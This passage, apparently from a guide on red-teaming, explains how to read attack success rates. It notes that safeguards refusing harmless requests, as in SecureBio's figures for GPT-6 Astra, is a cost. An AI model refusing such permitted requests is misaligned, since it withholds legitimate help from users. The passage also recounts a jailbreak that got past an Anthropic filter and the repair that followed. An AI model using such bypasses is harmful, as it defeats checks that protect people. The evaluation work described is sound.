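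The dispute then shifted to how severe the bypass was. Anthropic tested eight other models, including older ones of its own and one from a Chinese company, and all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration. It concluded that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* likewise links the controls to a jailbreak that Anthropic has since dealt with.

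The assessment of severity is Anthropic's own, and the company had an obvious interest in it. Still, the case shows that a rate, here 99%, was useful for checking the repair. No rate played a part in the account of why the government acted. Anthropic has since promised to give government testers early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards.

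Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to have their security tested. As ASIS International describes this duty, a developer can fulfil it whatever the attack success rate. A regulator who wants to know whether the developer is secure has to read the findings.

### Decisions that a rate can inform

A success rate is most useful for decisions about particular weaknesses and repairs. It is least useful for deciding how much risk to accept, because that also depends on the possible damage and on who might attack.

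| Decision | What the rate contributes | What else the decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which weakness to repair first | Repeated attempts show which attacks work reliably. | The severity and root cause of each |
| Whether a repair worked | The same attack should succeed less often than before. | New attacks by testers who know about the repair |
| Whether to test again | A rate for an old version, or from a weak team, is a reason to retest. | A record of changes to the system and news of better attack tools |
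| Which model to buy | Rates from the same test can rank the candidates. | A test with the buyer's own filters and permissions, and the share of harmless requests refused |
| Whether to release a model | A high rate against the finished product is a warning. | The effort behind each success, its severity, and the chance of catching misuse |
| Whether to accept the remaining risk | Very little | The possible loss, the likely attackers and the time needed to recover |

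A report should also give the share of harmless requests the system refuses, which is easy to forget. SecureBio, an outside organisation that tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI, found that it refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Whether that is a good trade depends on who uses the model.

For the shop, the rate and the log together support having a program check every refund against the returns policy, restricting what an ordinary employee's login can open, and then repeating the attacks that worked. They give the managers no basis for declaring the fine-tuned model safe. The managers also can't tell from the exercise whether letting an agent issue refunds of up to 200 euros is worth the risk, because that depends on how many customers would abuse the agent and how much the shop saves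 by using it.

### What a report of a success rate needs

A reader can interpret a success rate if the report also gives:

- the objectives as first agreed, what counted as reaching each one, and every later change
- the numbers behind the percentage, with an interval, and separate entries for objectives that the testers did not finish or never tried
- the attempts, working hours and money spent on each objective, including the point at which the testers gave up or ran out of time
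- the testers' skill, tools and access, and the methods and systems that were off limits
- every leg-up, with the result before and after it
- the exact version of the system and the dates of the test
- the furthest stage reached for each missed objective
- the share of the testers' actions that defenders detected, and the times to detection, containment and eviction
- the severity and root cause of each success
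- for AI systems, the judge's error rates and the share of harmless requests that the safeguards refused
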